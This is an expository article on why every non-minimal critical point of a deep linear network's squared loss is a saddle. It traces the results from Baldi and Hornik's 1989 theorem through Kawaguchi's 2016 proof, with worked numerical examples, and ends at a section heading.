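# How perturbation arguments show that every non-minimal critical point of a linear network's training loss is a saddle

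## Critical points, saddles and linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies an input vector x by several matrices in sequence, giving the output W_L ... W_1 x. The depth L is the number of matrices, and the entries of the matrices are the network's adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs close to a set of target outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets.

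The training loss is not a convex function of the weights. Finding the lowest point of a general non-convex function is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. For broad classes of linear networks, however, mathematicians have proved that every point where the gradient of the loss is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle, a point from which arbitrarily small changes to the weights can either raise or lower the loss. The proofs are perturbation arguments, which construct a small change to the weights that lowers the loss from any zero-gradient point that is not a global minimum.

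*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that practitioners rarely use linear networks, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix and so the network can compute only what a single matrix could. Linear networks are of theoretical interest because splitting one matrix into a product makes the training loss non-convex, while the algebra stays simple enough for complete proofs.

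### Slope and curvature

The loss F is a function of all the weights. The gradient of F is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. A setting of the weights where the gradient is zero is called a critical point, and gradient descent stops changing the weights there.

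A global minimum is a setting of the weights whose loss is no higher than the loss at any other setting. A local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than at any other setting within some small distance. Every global minimum is therefore a local minimum, but a local minimum may have a loss above the lowest possible. Many papers call such a non-global local minimum "spurious" or "bad". A local maximum is a setting whose loss is at least as high as at every nearby setting.

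A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, so there are parameter settings arbitrarily close to it with lower loss and others with higher loss. A proof that a point is a saddle has to supply an ascent direction as well as a descent direction, because a descent direction alone does not rule out a local maximum. A direction here can be a short curved path or a straight line.

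The usual way to look for such directions is to compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. At a critical point, a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by ½λt² plus terms of third and higher order. A negative eigenvalue therefore gives a descent direction and a positive one an ascent direction. If the eigenvalue is zero, the change in loss depends on the higher-order terms. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the function x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at x = 0 although 0 is its global minimum. The function x³ has the same first and second derivatives at 0, but it falls on one side and rises on the other.

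### Two weights, then three

The smallest linear network with more than one matrix has two weights, a and b, one input equal to 1 and one target equal to 1. Its loss is

½(ab − 1)².

The partial derivatives are (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. Both are zero when ab = 1, where the loss reaches its global minimum of zero. They are also zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½. Moving from the origin to (t, t) changes the loss to ½(1 − t²)², which is below ½ for every small nonzero t. Moving to (t, −t) changes it to ½(1 + t²)², which is above ½, so the origin is a saddle.

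Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, start from this example and map the loss over the whole plane. The loss is below its value at the origin exactly where the product ab lies between 0 and 2, and above it wherever a and b have opposite signs. Along the two axes, ab is zero and the loss stays at ½. Consistent with this, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, −1).

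Now add a third weight:

½(abc − 1)² = ½ − abc + ½a²b²c².

The expansion has no first- or second-order terms, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin, and the third-order term determines how the loss changes nearby. For small positive t, the loss is ½(1 − t³)² at (t, t, t), which is below ½, and ½(1 + t³)² at (−t, −t, −t), which is above ½. The origin is therefore again a saddle, but a much flatter one than with two weights. Moving every weight by t = 0.1 lowers the two-weight loss by about 0.01 and the three-weight loss by about 0.001. Near the origin, each partial derivative has size about t with two weights and about t² with three.

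These losses illustrate the two kinds of saddle. A strict saddle has a Hessian with at least one negative eigenvalue, as ½(ab − 1)² does at the origin. A non-strict saddle has a Hessian with no negative eigenvalue, so the loss decreases only through terms of third order or higher. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, give the three-weight loss as an example of a non-strict saddle and also treat the general network with all its weights at zero. The first non-constant term of the expansion there has order L, so the zero setting is a saddle unless the inputs and targets are entirely uncorrelated, and the saddle is non-strict for three or more matrices.

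The proofs need more than the Hessian because of non-strict saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The same is true at a global minimum. For example, at any point with ab = 1, the Hessian of the two-weight loss has eigenvalues a² + b² and zero, with the zero eigenvalue in the direction along the curve of minima. So for deeper networks, no test that uses only first and second derivatives can distinguish all the saddles from the minima.

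### The loss as a function of the product

For a general linear network, let the columns of a matrix X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the corresponding targets. The squared loss is ½‖W_L ... W_1 X − Y‖², where ‖·‖² denotes the sum of the squared entries. The loss depends on the weights only through their product A = W_L ... W_1, so we can write it either as a function of the product, f(A) = ½‖AX − Y‖², or as a function of the weights, F(W_1, ..., W_L) = f(W_L ... W_1). *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) describes F as a composition of two maps, one from the weights to A and one from A to the loss. When L = 2 and X is the identity matrix, minimising F is matrix factorisation, in which Y is approximated as closely as possible by a product W_2 W_1.

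A continuous function is convex if its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The function f is convex because AX − Y changes linearly with A and a sum of squares is convex. Every critical point of a convex function is a global minimum, so training a single matrix is easy.

F is also convex in each matrix separately. For any matrix W_i, we can write the product as A = P W_i Q, where P is the product of the matrices applied after W_i and Q is the product of those applied before it (either may be the identity). With P and Q fixed, A is linear in W_i, so the argument for f still applies. The argument fails when several matrices vary together, because A then contains products of unknowns. For example, the two-weight loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the origin, halfway between them, so it is not convex.

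Let G be the gradient of f at A, which for the squared loss is (AX − Y)Xᵀ. By the chain rule, the gradient of F with respect to W_i is PᵀGQᵀ, so the weights form a critical point if this matrix is zero for every i from 1 to L. If G itself is zero, A minimises the convex function f and the weights are a global minimum. The product PᵀGQᵀ can also be zero for every i when G is not. At the origin of the two-weight loss, for example, G equals −1, so increasing ab would reduce the loss, but the derivative with respect to each weight is zero because it contains the other weight as a factor. Trager and colleagues use "spurious" only for critical points of this sort, which the factorisation itself creates, and not for non-global local minima. Most of the work in the later proofs deals with these points.

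Three notions from linear algebra recur throughout. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. Its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection). The matrix Σ has non-negative numbers, called the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values.

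A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. A hidden layer is the list of numbers that one matrix passes to the next, and its width is the length of that list. A bottleneck is a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output, and it limits the rank of A. The reachable matrices then no longer form a convex set. For example, with 2 × 2 matrices and a hidden layer of width 1, both diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) are reachable, but the matrix halfway between them has rank 2, so it is not reachable. The convexity of f therefore helps less directly than it does without a bottleneck.

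### A running example

One loss will serve to make the arguments concrete:

½‖W_L ... W_1 − Y‖², with Y = diag(3, 2, 1).

The example has three inputs and three outputs, the training inputs form the identity matrix, and G is A − Y. It is more general than it looks, because Wendin and Altafini show that, with enough data of full rank and hidden layers at least as wide as the output, one can absorb the inputs into the weights and rotate the problem until the target is a diagonal matrix of singular values.

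*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2022) gives a formula for the loss at every critical point, assuming the relevant singular values are distinct. Here, the formula implies that A at a critical point is always Y with some of its diagonal entries replaced by zero, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the replaced entries. If every hidden layer has width 3 or more, any of the eight subsets of {3, 2, 1} can occur, and the possible losses are 7, 6.5, 5, 4.5, 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0. Only 0 is the global minimum, so if the general result holds, every critical point at the other seven levels is a saddle.

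One such point has L = 2 and both matrices equal to diag(√3, 0, 0). The product is diag(3, 0, 0), the loss is 2.5, and both gradients vanish. Adding a small nonzero t to the second diagonal entry of each matrix changes the product to diag(3, t², 0) and lowers the loss to 2.5 − 2t² + ½t⁴. Adding t in one matrix and −t in the other raises the loss to 2.5 + 2t² + ½t⁴. A perturbation that lowers the loss is easy to find here because the weights have an unused slot for the missing entry 2. It is harder to find at critical points that have no free slot or whose matrices are far from diagonal.

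### The claim at stake

Perturbation arguments show that if a critical point is not a global minimum, there are weights arbitrarily close to it with strictly lower loss. Since every local minimum of a differentiable function is a critical point, this is equivalent to saying that every local minimum is global. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for linear networks of any depth and any widths, with the squared loss and mild conditions on the data.

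The small perturbation must not increase the loss. If it does, the original point could still be a local minimum, even if a descending path starts from the perturbed point. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of an older proof about wide networks with a nonlinear hidden layer to this mistake. The proof showed that a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum begins arbitrarily close to any starting point, but the short step to the beginning of that path could raise the loss.

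Ascent is the easier half of the saddle property, and Lejay and colleagues have a short argument for it that works at any depth. In the running example it goes as follows. Suppose first that the product A at a critical point is not zero, and multiply all the weights by a common factor close to 1. The product becomes μA for some μ near 1, and the loss becomes

½‖Y‖² − μ⟨A, Y⟩ + ½μ²‖A‖²,

where ⟨A, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. As a function of μ this is a parabola that opens upward. Its slope at μ = 1 is zero because the point is critical, so the loss rises whether the weights grow or shrink.

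If A is zero, we can go through the matrices one by one from the input side and, whenever the product so far would become zero, add a tiny matrix to the current one to keep the product non-zero. The full product is then δZ, with δ small and positive and Z a non-zero matrix. Reversing the sign of one of the added matrices changes the product to −δZ. The two losses are ½‖Y‖² − δ⟨Z, Y⟩ + ½δ²‖Z‖² and ½‖Y‖² + δ⟨Z, Y⟩ + ½δ²‖Z‖². Their average exceeds ½‖Y‖², the loss at the starting point, so at least one of them does too. The same argument works for general training data as long as no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others. The loss then has no local maxima, so any critical point with a descent direction is a saddle.

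From a saddle, some arbitrarily small step always lowers the loss, whereas small steps that only lower the loss cannot leave the region around a strict local minimum. If poor minima were everywhere, one would have to search the whole space of weights, whose volume, as Kawaguchi notes, grows exponentially with the number of weights. Sun and colleagues distinguish two errors. The first is the gap between the loss at which training stops and the loss it would approach if it ran forever, and the second is the gap between that limit and the global minimum. If training converges to a local minimum and every local minimum is global, the second error is zero. The first remains, and it can be considerable near a non-strict saddle, where the gradient is tiny and the Hessian has no direction of downward curvature.

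## 1989: the two-layer linear network

In the late 1980s researchers trained neural networks by gradient descent, using back-propagation to compute the gradient efficiently. Many simulations had led them to believe that poor local minima were not a serious obstacle, but nobody had proved this. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave this as a reason to study linear networks carefully. They proved that for linear networks with two weight matrices and the squared loss, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

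### The assumptions

The network has n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of width p, where p is at most n. Its loss is ½‖W_2W_1X − Y‖². The original paper omits the ½, so its loss values are twice those given here.

The theorem needs two conditions on the data. The first is that XXᵀ, the covariance matrix of the inputs up to centring and scale, is invertible. This holds when no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others. If the rank of the product were unrestricted, a single matrix would then minimise the loss, namely the ordinary least-squares solution

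M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The second condition concerns the matrix

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ,

which must have n distinct, positive eigenvalues λ_1 > λ_2 > ... > λ_n. Since Σ equals (MX)(MX)ᵀ, it is the covariance matrix of the least-squares predictions. Its eigenvectors u_1, ..., u_n are perpendicular directions in the output space, and λ_i measures how much the predictions vary along u_i.

Baldi and Hornik regarded these conditions as mild. Random data satisfy them with probability one, and adding a little noise restores them when they fail. If some eigenvalues coincide, the geometry stays the same but the formulas become more complicated. Zhou and Liang (2017), in *Critical Points of Neural Networks*, later removed all the conditions on the data.

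The interesting case is p < n, where the hidden layer is a bottleneck and the network cannot represent M, because M has rank n.

### The form of the critical points

Because MXXᵀ = YXᵀ, the gradient G = (AX − Y)Xᵀ with respect to the product A equals (A − M)XXᵀ. A critical point therefore satisfies two equations, one for each weight matrix:

W_2ᵀ(A − M)XXᵀ = 0 and (A − M)XXᵀW_1ᵀ = 0.

In the first equation we can cancel XXᵀ, which leaves W_2ᵀ(A − M) = 0. Every column of A − M is then perpendicular to the columns of W_2. But every column of A lies in the span of the columns of W_2, because A = W_2W_1. So A must be the part of M that lies inside that span:

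A = ΠM,

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of W_2. This step uses only the gradient with respect to W_1. It therefore holds whenever W_1 is the best possible choice for a given W_2, even if W_2 itself is not critical.

Multiplying the second equation on the right by W_2ᵀ turns W_1ᵀW_2ᵀ into Aᵀ, and substituting A = ΠM then gives ΠΣΠ = ΣΠ. The left side is symmetric, so the right side is too, and hence ΣΠ = ΠΣ. If u is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, then Σ(Πu) = ΠΣu = λΠu, so Πu is either zero or an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are distinct, so Πu must be a multiple of u, and because Π is a projection, that multiple is 0 or 1. Therefore Π is the projection onto the span of at most p of the eigenvectors u_1, ..., u_n.

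At every critical point, then, the product is the least-squares solution projected onto the span of a few chosen eigenvectors of Σ. The choice also determines the loss. Expanding the square with A = ΠM gives

½‖AX − Y‖² = ½‖Y‖² − ½ tr(ΠΣ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. At a critical point tr(ΠΣ) is the sum of the chosen eigenvalues, so each chosen eigenvector lowers the loss by half its eigenvalue.

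If W_2 has full rank p, the weights themselves take the form

W_2 = UC and W_1 = C⁻¹UᵀM,

where the p columns of U are the chosen eigenvectors and C is any invertible p × p matrix. Changing C changes the weights but leaves the product alone, so each choice of eigenvectors gives a continuous family of critical points. When Baldi and Hornik call the minimum unique, they mean that the product A is unique.

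The derivation above follows Baldi and Lu's *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011). The 1989 paper used separate arguments for W_2 of full rank and of lower rank, and Baldi and Lu replaced them with a single argument. They also showed that the results hold for complex numbers.

The critical points of the two-layer network can be listed explicitly, which is rare for a non-convex loss and makes the network a useful test case. Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019), in *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, used the list to check algorithms that search for critical points numerically. Their network had 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs. If we count one critical point for each set of at most 4 of the 16 eigenvectors, its loss has one minimum and 2,516 saddles. All three algorithms they compared could find true critical points, but none sampled them without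 bias. Points where the gradient was small, but not small enough, could also differ markedly from true critical points.

### The link to principal component analysis

The lowest loss comes from choosing the p largest eigenvalues. An important case is the autoencoder, a network whose targets are its own inputs, so that Y = X. Its hidden layer is usually narrow, which forces the network to compress the data. For a linear autoencoder, M is the identity, Σ is XXᵀ, and the product at a critical point is the projection Π. At the global minimum, the network projects each input onto the p directions along which the data vary most. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the same directions.

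The hidden units need not correspond to individual principal components. When C is the identity, the i-th hidden unit computes u_iᵀx, the i-th principal component of the input x. With any other C, the hidden units hold mixtures of the components. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at a rather random-looking C. They thought this explained why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to principal components, and why the hidden units seemed to contribute equally.

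For general targets, a change of variables used by Trager and colleagues gives much the same result. Let R be the symmetric square root of XXᵀ, and let Q = YXᵀR⁻¹. The squared error ‖AX − Y‖² equals ‖AR − Q‖² up to a constant. Since R is invertible, AR ranges over the same low-rank matrices as A does, so minimising the loss means finding the matrix of rank at most p that is closest to Q. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the p largest singular values of Q and setting the others to zero gives this matrix. Those singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ.

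The global minimum alone does not require a new theory, and Baldi and Hornik acknowledged that standard eigenvalue algorithms compute it more efficiently than gradient descent. Their contribution was to describe the other critical points, which matter for any method that improves the weights by small steps.

### Tilting an eigenvector

At a critical point where W_2 has full rank p but the chosen eigenvectors are not the top p, there is a chosen eigenvector u_j and an omitted one u_i with λ_i > λ_j. In the example with loss 2.5 in the previous section, both matrices had an unused slot where a missing singular value could grow. Here every slot is in use, so adding u_i as an extra direction would exceed the width of the hidden layer. The 1989 proof instead turns u_j slightly towards u_i.

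For a small ε, replace u_j by

ũ = (u_j + εu_i)/√(1 + ε²).

The square root keeps the length equal to 1, and ũ is still perpendicular to the other chosen eigenvectors. Let Ũ be the matrix U with u_j replaced by ũ, and set

W̃_2 = ŨC and W̃_1 = C⁻¹ŨᵀM.

Both matrices approach the original ones as ε goes to zero. Because W̃_1 is the best first matrix for W̃_2, the formula with tr(ΠΣ) still gives the loss, even though the new point is not critical. The other chosen eigenvectors contribute to the trace exactly as before. In place of λ_j, the tilted vector contributes

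ũᵀΣũ = (λ_j + ε²λ_i)/(1 + ε²) = λ_j + (λ_i − λ_j)ε²/(1 + ε²).

There is no term in ε alone because u_i and u_j are perpendicular eigenvectors, so u_iᵀΣu_j = 0. The loss falls by

½(λ_i − λ_j)ε²/(1 + ε²),

which is positive for every nonzero ε. The critical point is therefore not a local minimum. Since the loss has no local maxima, as the previous section showed, the point is a saddle.

Both matrices have to change. At a critical point each matrix is already the best choice given the other, so turning W_2 alone cannot lower the loss. The size of the decrease depends on the gap between the two eigenvalues. With a tilt of 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.025 if the gap is 5 but only about 0.0005 if the gap is 0.1. The proof works for any gap above zero, however small the decrease.

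The remaining critical points are those where W_2 has rank below p. Baldi and Hornik dealt with them in an appendix by first changing W_1 slightly without changing the product, then moving W_2 to lower the loss.

### The running example with one hidden unit

Suppose the running example, with Y = diag(3, 2, 1) and identity inputs, has a single hidden unit. Then W_2 is a column of three numbers and W_1 is a row of three numbers. Here M = Y and Σ = diag(9, 4, 1), whose eigenvectors are the three coordinate axes. With width 1 we can choose one eigenvector or none, so there are four kinds of critical point.

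| Eigenvalue chosen | Product A | Loss | Eigenvectors worth tilting towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | diag(3, 0, 0) | 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 | none (global minimum) |
| 4 | diag(0, 2, 0) | 7 − 2 = 5 | u_1 |
| 1 | diag(0, 0, 1) | 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 | u_1 and u_2 |
| none | 0 | 7 | does not apply, since W_2 = 0 |

The minimum is now 2.5 and no longer 0, because a product of rank 1 can match only one of the three entries.

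At the point with loss 5, one choice of weights is W_2 = (0, √2, 0)ᵀ and W_1 = (0, √2, 0). A tilt of ε = 0.1 towards u_1 gives a product whose upper-left 2 × 2 block is approximately

0.030  0.198
0.297  1.980

and whose other entries are zero. The tilt does some damage. The two off-diagonal entries should be zero, and they add about 0.064 to the loss. The entry that should be 3 has grown from 0 to only 0.030, but since its error was so large, this small improvement takes about 0.089 off the loss. After a further cost of about 0.0002 for the entry that should be 2, the loss is about 4.975. The formula gives the same figure, with a fall of ½ × 5 × 0.01/1.01.

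If u_2 turns through an angle θ towards u_1, with W_1 adjusted to match, the loss is 5 − 2.5 sin²θ. It falls steadily to 2.5 as θ increases to 90 degrees, so in this example the descent direction leads to the global minimum. Turning u_2 towards u_3 raises the loss, because the eigenvalue 1 is smaller than 4.

Tilting towards either of two eigenvectors lowers the loss at the point with loss 6.5, but only one such eigenvector exists at the point with loss 5. Baldi generalized this pattern in a companion paper, *Linear Learning*, arguing that a saddle with lower loss has fewer directions of escape and is therefore harder to leave. Baldi and Hornik had already warned that gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle even though there are no poor local minima. Simulations by Cottrell, Munro and Zipser suggested to them that this was unlikely in practice. Back-propagation usually updated the weights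 after one or a few training examples, so the update differed from the true gradient and need not be zero at a saddle.

### Cases the proof leaves open

The theorem assumes that every weight is free to vary. Baldi also considered networks in which some matrix entries are fixed, for instance at zero where two units are not connected. With a single matrix, every local minimum is still global under such constraints, because they restrict a convex problem to a convex set. With two matrices, the reachable products need not form a convex set even when the hidden layer is wide, and Baldi suspected that non-global local minima might then appear. Baldi and Lu later called it a common misconception that linear networks never have such minima, and gave restricted connectivity as the main exception. They did not treat hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

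Baldi and Hornik thought that networks with nonlinear units would be more difficult, but they wrote, without proof, that the main features of the landscape "hold true in the case of linear networks with several hidden layers". Kawaguchi treats this sentence as a two-part conjecture that the loss is convex in each matrix when the others stay fixed, and that every local minimum is global. The previous section gave the short argument for the first part, but the second is harder to prove.

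Baldi offered an informal argument for the second part. He took the narrowest hidden layer, of width p, and multiplied together all the matrices on each side of it, which reduces the deep network to a two-layer network with matrices B_2 and B_1. As the original weights vary, B_2 and B_1 can be any matrices of the right shape. Baldi inferred that any local minimum of the deep network must correspond to a local minimum of the two-layer network, whose local minima are all global. He added that the same does not hold for saddles, because the gradients of the two networks are very different.

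Kawaguchi showed that this reasoning is incomplete. Two models can represent the same set of matrices and still have different local minima, because they can differ in which matrices a small change to the weights can reach. His counterexample uses one weight w in several places, so that the product is w(w + w + w²) = 2w² + w³. This expression can equal any real number, as can a single free number a. But it has a local minimum at w = 0 that is not global, whereas a has no local minimum.

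An ordinary deep linear network does not reuse weights in this way, but the same difficulty can still arise. Suppose B_1 is itself a product of two 2 × 2 matrices, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), so that B_1 = 0. In the two-layer network, a small change could turn B_1 into a matrix with a tiny nonzero number δ in the lower-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Small changes to the two factors cannot produce this matrix. Its top row is zero, but the top row of the first factor is still close to (1, 0), so the rows of the second factor must be linearly dependent. The second factor's bottom row is still close to (0, 1), so every row of the product is a multiple of some vector close to (0, 1), and the required bottom row (δ, 0) is not. A small change that lowers the loss of the two-layer network may therefore be impossible to reproduce with small changes to the deep network's weights.

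The 1989 proof does not extend directly either. For two layers, the product at a critical point is M projected onto the span of the columns of W_2. Kawaguchi points out that in a deeper network the projection is onto the span of the columns of W_L ... W_2, which in general is not the span of the columns of B_2. The formula that the two-layer proof uses is therefore not available for the collapsed pair.

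Baldi and Lu proved the first part of the conjecture. They took a product of five matrices, fixed all but the middle one, and showed that the loss is convex in it. If XXᵀ is invertible and the products on either side of the middle matrix have full rank, a unique middle matrix minimises the loss, and they gave a formula for it. They also stated that optimising one matrix at a time converges to a critical point, which has full rank with probability one if the starting weights are random. This does not establish that the procedure reaches the global minimum, because a critical point of full rank can be a saddle, like the point with loss 5 in the running example. Kawaguchi records that they left the second part, that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, for future work.

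## 2014 to 2016: the first proof for deep linear networks

For 27 years after Baldi and Hornik suggested that their result extended to deeper linear networks, nobody proved that every local minimum of such a network is global. Interest in the question revived as researchers trained much larger nonlinear networks and found that gradient descent reached about the same loss from different random initial weights. Theorists looked for an explanation in the geometry of the loss, and several concluded that saddles were a bigger obstacle than poor local minima.

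### Plateaus and sudden drops

When a nonlinear network is trained, its loss often stays almost constant for a long time and then falls sharply. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same happens in linear networks and derived exact formulas for the learning curves. They assumed that XXᵀ is the identity and that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous in time. They also chose starting weights whose singular vectors line up from one matrix to the next and with those of YXᵀ.

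Under these assumptions a network with two matrices splits into independent two-weight problems, one for each singular value s of YXᵀ, with loss ½(ab − s)². If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. While u is small its growth rate is proportional to u, so a start near zero means a long wait. The time needed to learn s is roughly (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is the starting value of u, so the network learns large singular values first.

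Suppose each product starts at 10⁻⁶ in the running example, where Y = diag(3, 2, 1) and the network has two matrices. The entries 3, 2 and 1 reach half their final values at about 2.5τ, 3.6τ and 6.9τ. The loss begins at 7, slows briefly as it passes 2.5, and stays just under 0.5 from about 4.5τ to 5.5τ before it falls to zero. The saddles where the network has matched none of the entries, only the largest, or the two largest have losses of 7, 2.5 and 0.5. The plateaus occur where the weights pass close to these saddles.

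The formulas also matched simulations that started from small random weights without the special alignment. A network with nonlinear (tanh) units learned the same task in much the same way, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task. For more than two matrices, they solved the equations only from specially aligned starting points. These solutions describe particular training runs and do not rule out poor local minima elsewhere.

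### Saddles in high dimensions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles are the main difficulty in training large networks. They relied on a result by the physicists Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions of many variables. Critical points where such a function has a higher value tend to have a larger fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues, and exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. Critical points with a high loss are therefore almost all saddles, and almost all local minima have a loss near that of the global minimum.

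If each eigenvalue were independently positive or negative with equal probability, all of them would be positive about once in a thousand times with 10 variables and about once in 10³⁰ times with 100 variables. Real Hessian eigenvalues are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks trained on shrunken images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. They located critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from weights near those visited during training and half from random weights. The fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues rose with the loss, as predicted. But the eigenvalues did not have the distribution that the random-function theory predicts, and many were close to zero.

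Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that searches for critical points often end in places where the gradient is not zero but lies almost entirely in the kernel of the Hessian. Some of the points in earlier studies may therefore not have been critical points, which weakens their evidence. Dauphin and colleagues also did not derive a link between a network's loss and a random Gaussian function. They only observed a resemblance in experiments.

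### The spin-glass model

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to supply that derivation for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the L weights along it if every unit on the path is active, and zero otherwise.

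To make the sum tractable, they assumed that each path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network many paths share an input. They assumed that every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the data. They also assumed that a small set of distinct weights is enough, that every combination of these weights occurs about equally often, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. The loss then becomes a polynomial of degree L with random Gaussian coefficients, on a sphere. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model from physics of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions.

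Existing theorems about spin glasses then describe the loss of very large networks. All critical points with only a few negative Hessian eigenvalues lie in a band of losses just above the global minimum, and the critical points above the band are saddles with many negative eigenvalues. So the model has local minima that are not global, but their losses are close to the global minimum.

Choromanska and colleagues compared this with 1,000 networks trained on shrunken MNIST images, each with one hidden layer of between 25 and 500 units. As the networks grew, their final test losses became more alike. Where they computed the Hessian, only about 1% of its eigenvalues were negative.

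They described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic", and Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, later extended the model beyond ReLUs but still called the original assumptions very strong. Kawaguchi pointed out that, oddly, the targets Y vanish from the simplified loss under the original assumptions, so the model gives the same landscape whether the training labels are right or wrong.

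### Kawaguchi's theorem

Kawaguchi's 2016 theorem concerns the squared loss of an actual linear network on fixed data, so it needs no assumptions about randomness. It requires three conditions on the data:

- XXᵀ is invertible.
- The network has no more outputs than inputs, and the rank of XYᵀ equals the number of outputs.
- The eigenvalues of Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ are distinct.

Let p be the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For any number of matrices L ≥ 2 and any layer widths, the theorem states:

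1. The loss is neither convex nor concave.
2. No local minimum has a loss above the lowest possible.
3. All critical points other than the global minima are saddles.
4. If the middle product W_{L−1} ... W_2 has rank p, the Hessian at every saddle has a negative eigenvalue.

For L = 2, the middle product contains no matrices and counts as the identity, which always has rank p. Every saddle of a two-matrix network is therefore strict. Kawaguchi showed that non-strict saddles also exist for L ≥ 3.

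The second part proves the 1989 conjecture and extends it to networks with different numbers of inputs and outputs and hidden layers of any width. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) proves the second part without any of the conditions on the data.

### Rank conditions from the Hessian

Let T = W_L ... W_2 be the product of all the matrices after the first, so that A = TW_1. The gradient with respect to W_1 is zero when TᵀG = 0. The algebra from the two-layer case then gives A = ΠM, where M is the least-squares solution and Π is now the projection onto the column space of T. Also as in the two-layer case, setting the gradient with respect to W_L to zero implies that this space is spanned by some of the eigenvectors of Σ.

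For a deeper network these equations are not enough, so Kawaguchi also used the second derivatives. Pick any matrix W_k other than W_1, and write

A = P W_k S W_1,

where P is the product of the matrices after W_k and S is the product of those between W_1 and W_k. Either product is the identity if it contains no matrices. Change W_1 by tV and W_k by tεU, where t and ε are small numbers and TV = 0. The change to W_1 has no effect alone, because T sends it to zero. Together the two changes alter the product A by

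tεPUSW_1 + t²εPUSV.

Because the gradient with respect to W_k is zero, the part proportional to t has no first-order effect on the loss. The loss changes by

t²(ε⟨G, PUSV⟩ + ½ε²‖PUSW_1X‖²)

plus terms of third and higher order in t. If ⟨G, PUSV⟩ is not zero, we can choose the sign of U to make it negative, then choose ε small enough that the ε² term cannot cancel it. The Hessian then has a negative eigenvalue.

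If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, ⟨G, PUSV⟩ must therefore be zero for every U and every V with TV = 0. Taking V = vzᵀ, with Tv = 0 and z arbitrary, shows that this happens only if PᵀG = 0 or S sends to zero every vector that T sends to zero. The converse of the last condition always holds, since T = PW_kS. So for every k from 2 to L, one of two things is true:

- PᵀG = 0, or
- T and S have the same kernel, and therefore the same rank.

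Kawaguchi derived this condition by writing out blocks of the Hessian and applying a standard test for matrices without negative eigenvalues. The same derivation covers Hessians with no positive eigenvalue, which helps rule out local maxima.

The two-matrix critical point with both matrices equal to diag(√3, 0, 0) violates the condition. Here S is the identity, T is W_2, and G = diag(0, −2, −1). T has a kernel but S does not, and PᵀG = G is nonzero. The Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue, which agrees with the descent direction found in the first section.

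Kawaguchi's other condition is that if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, then either G = 0 or the columns of T span the same space as the eigenvectors of Σ with the r largest eigenvalues, where r is the rank of T. The tilt from 1989 shows why. If the span includes u_j but omits some u_i with a larger eigenvalue, a slight rotation of the columns of W_L turns u_j towards u_i, and a small change to W_1 restores the best fit for the new T. The other matrices do not have to change. As in the two-layer case, the loss falls at second order, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

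### The three cases of the proof

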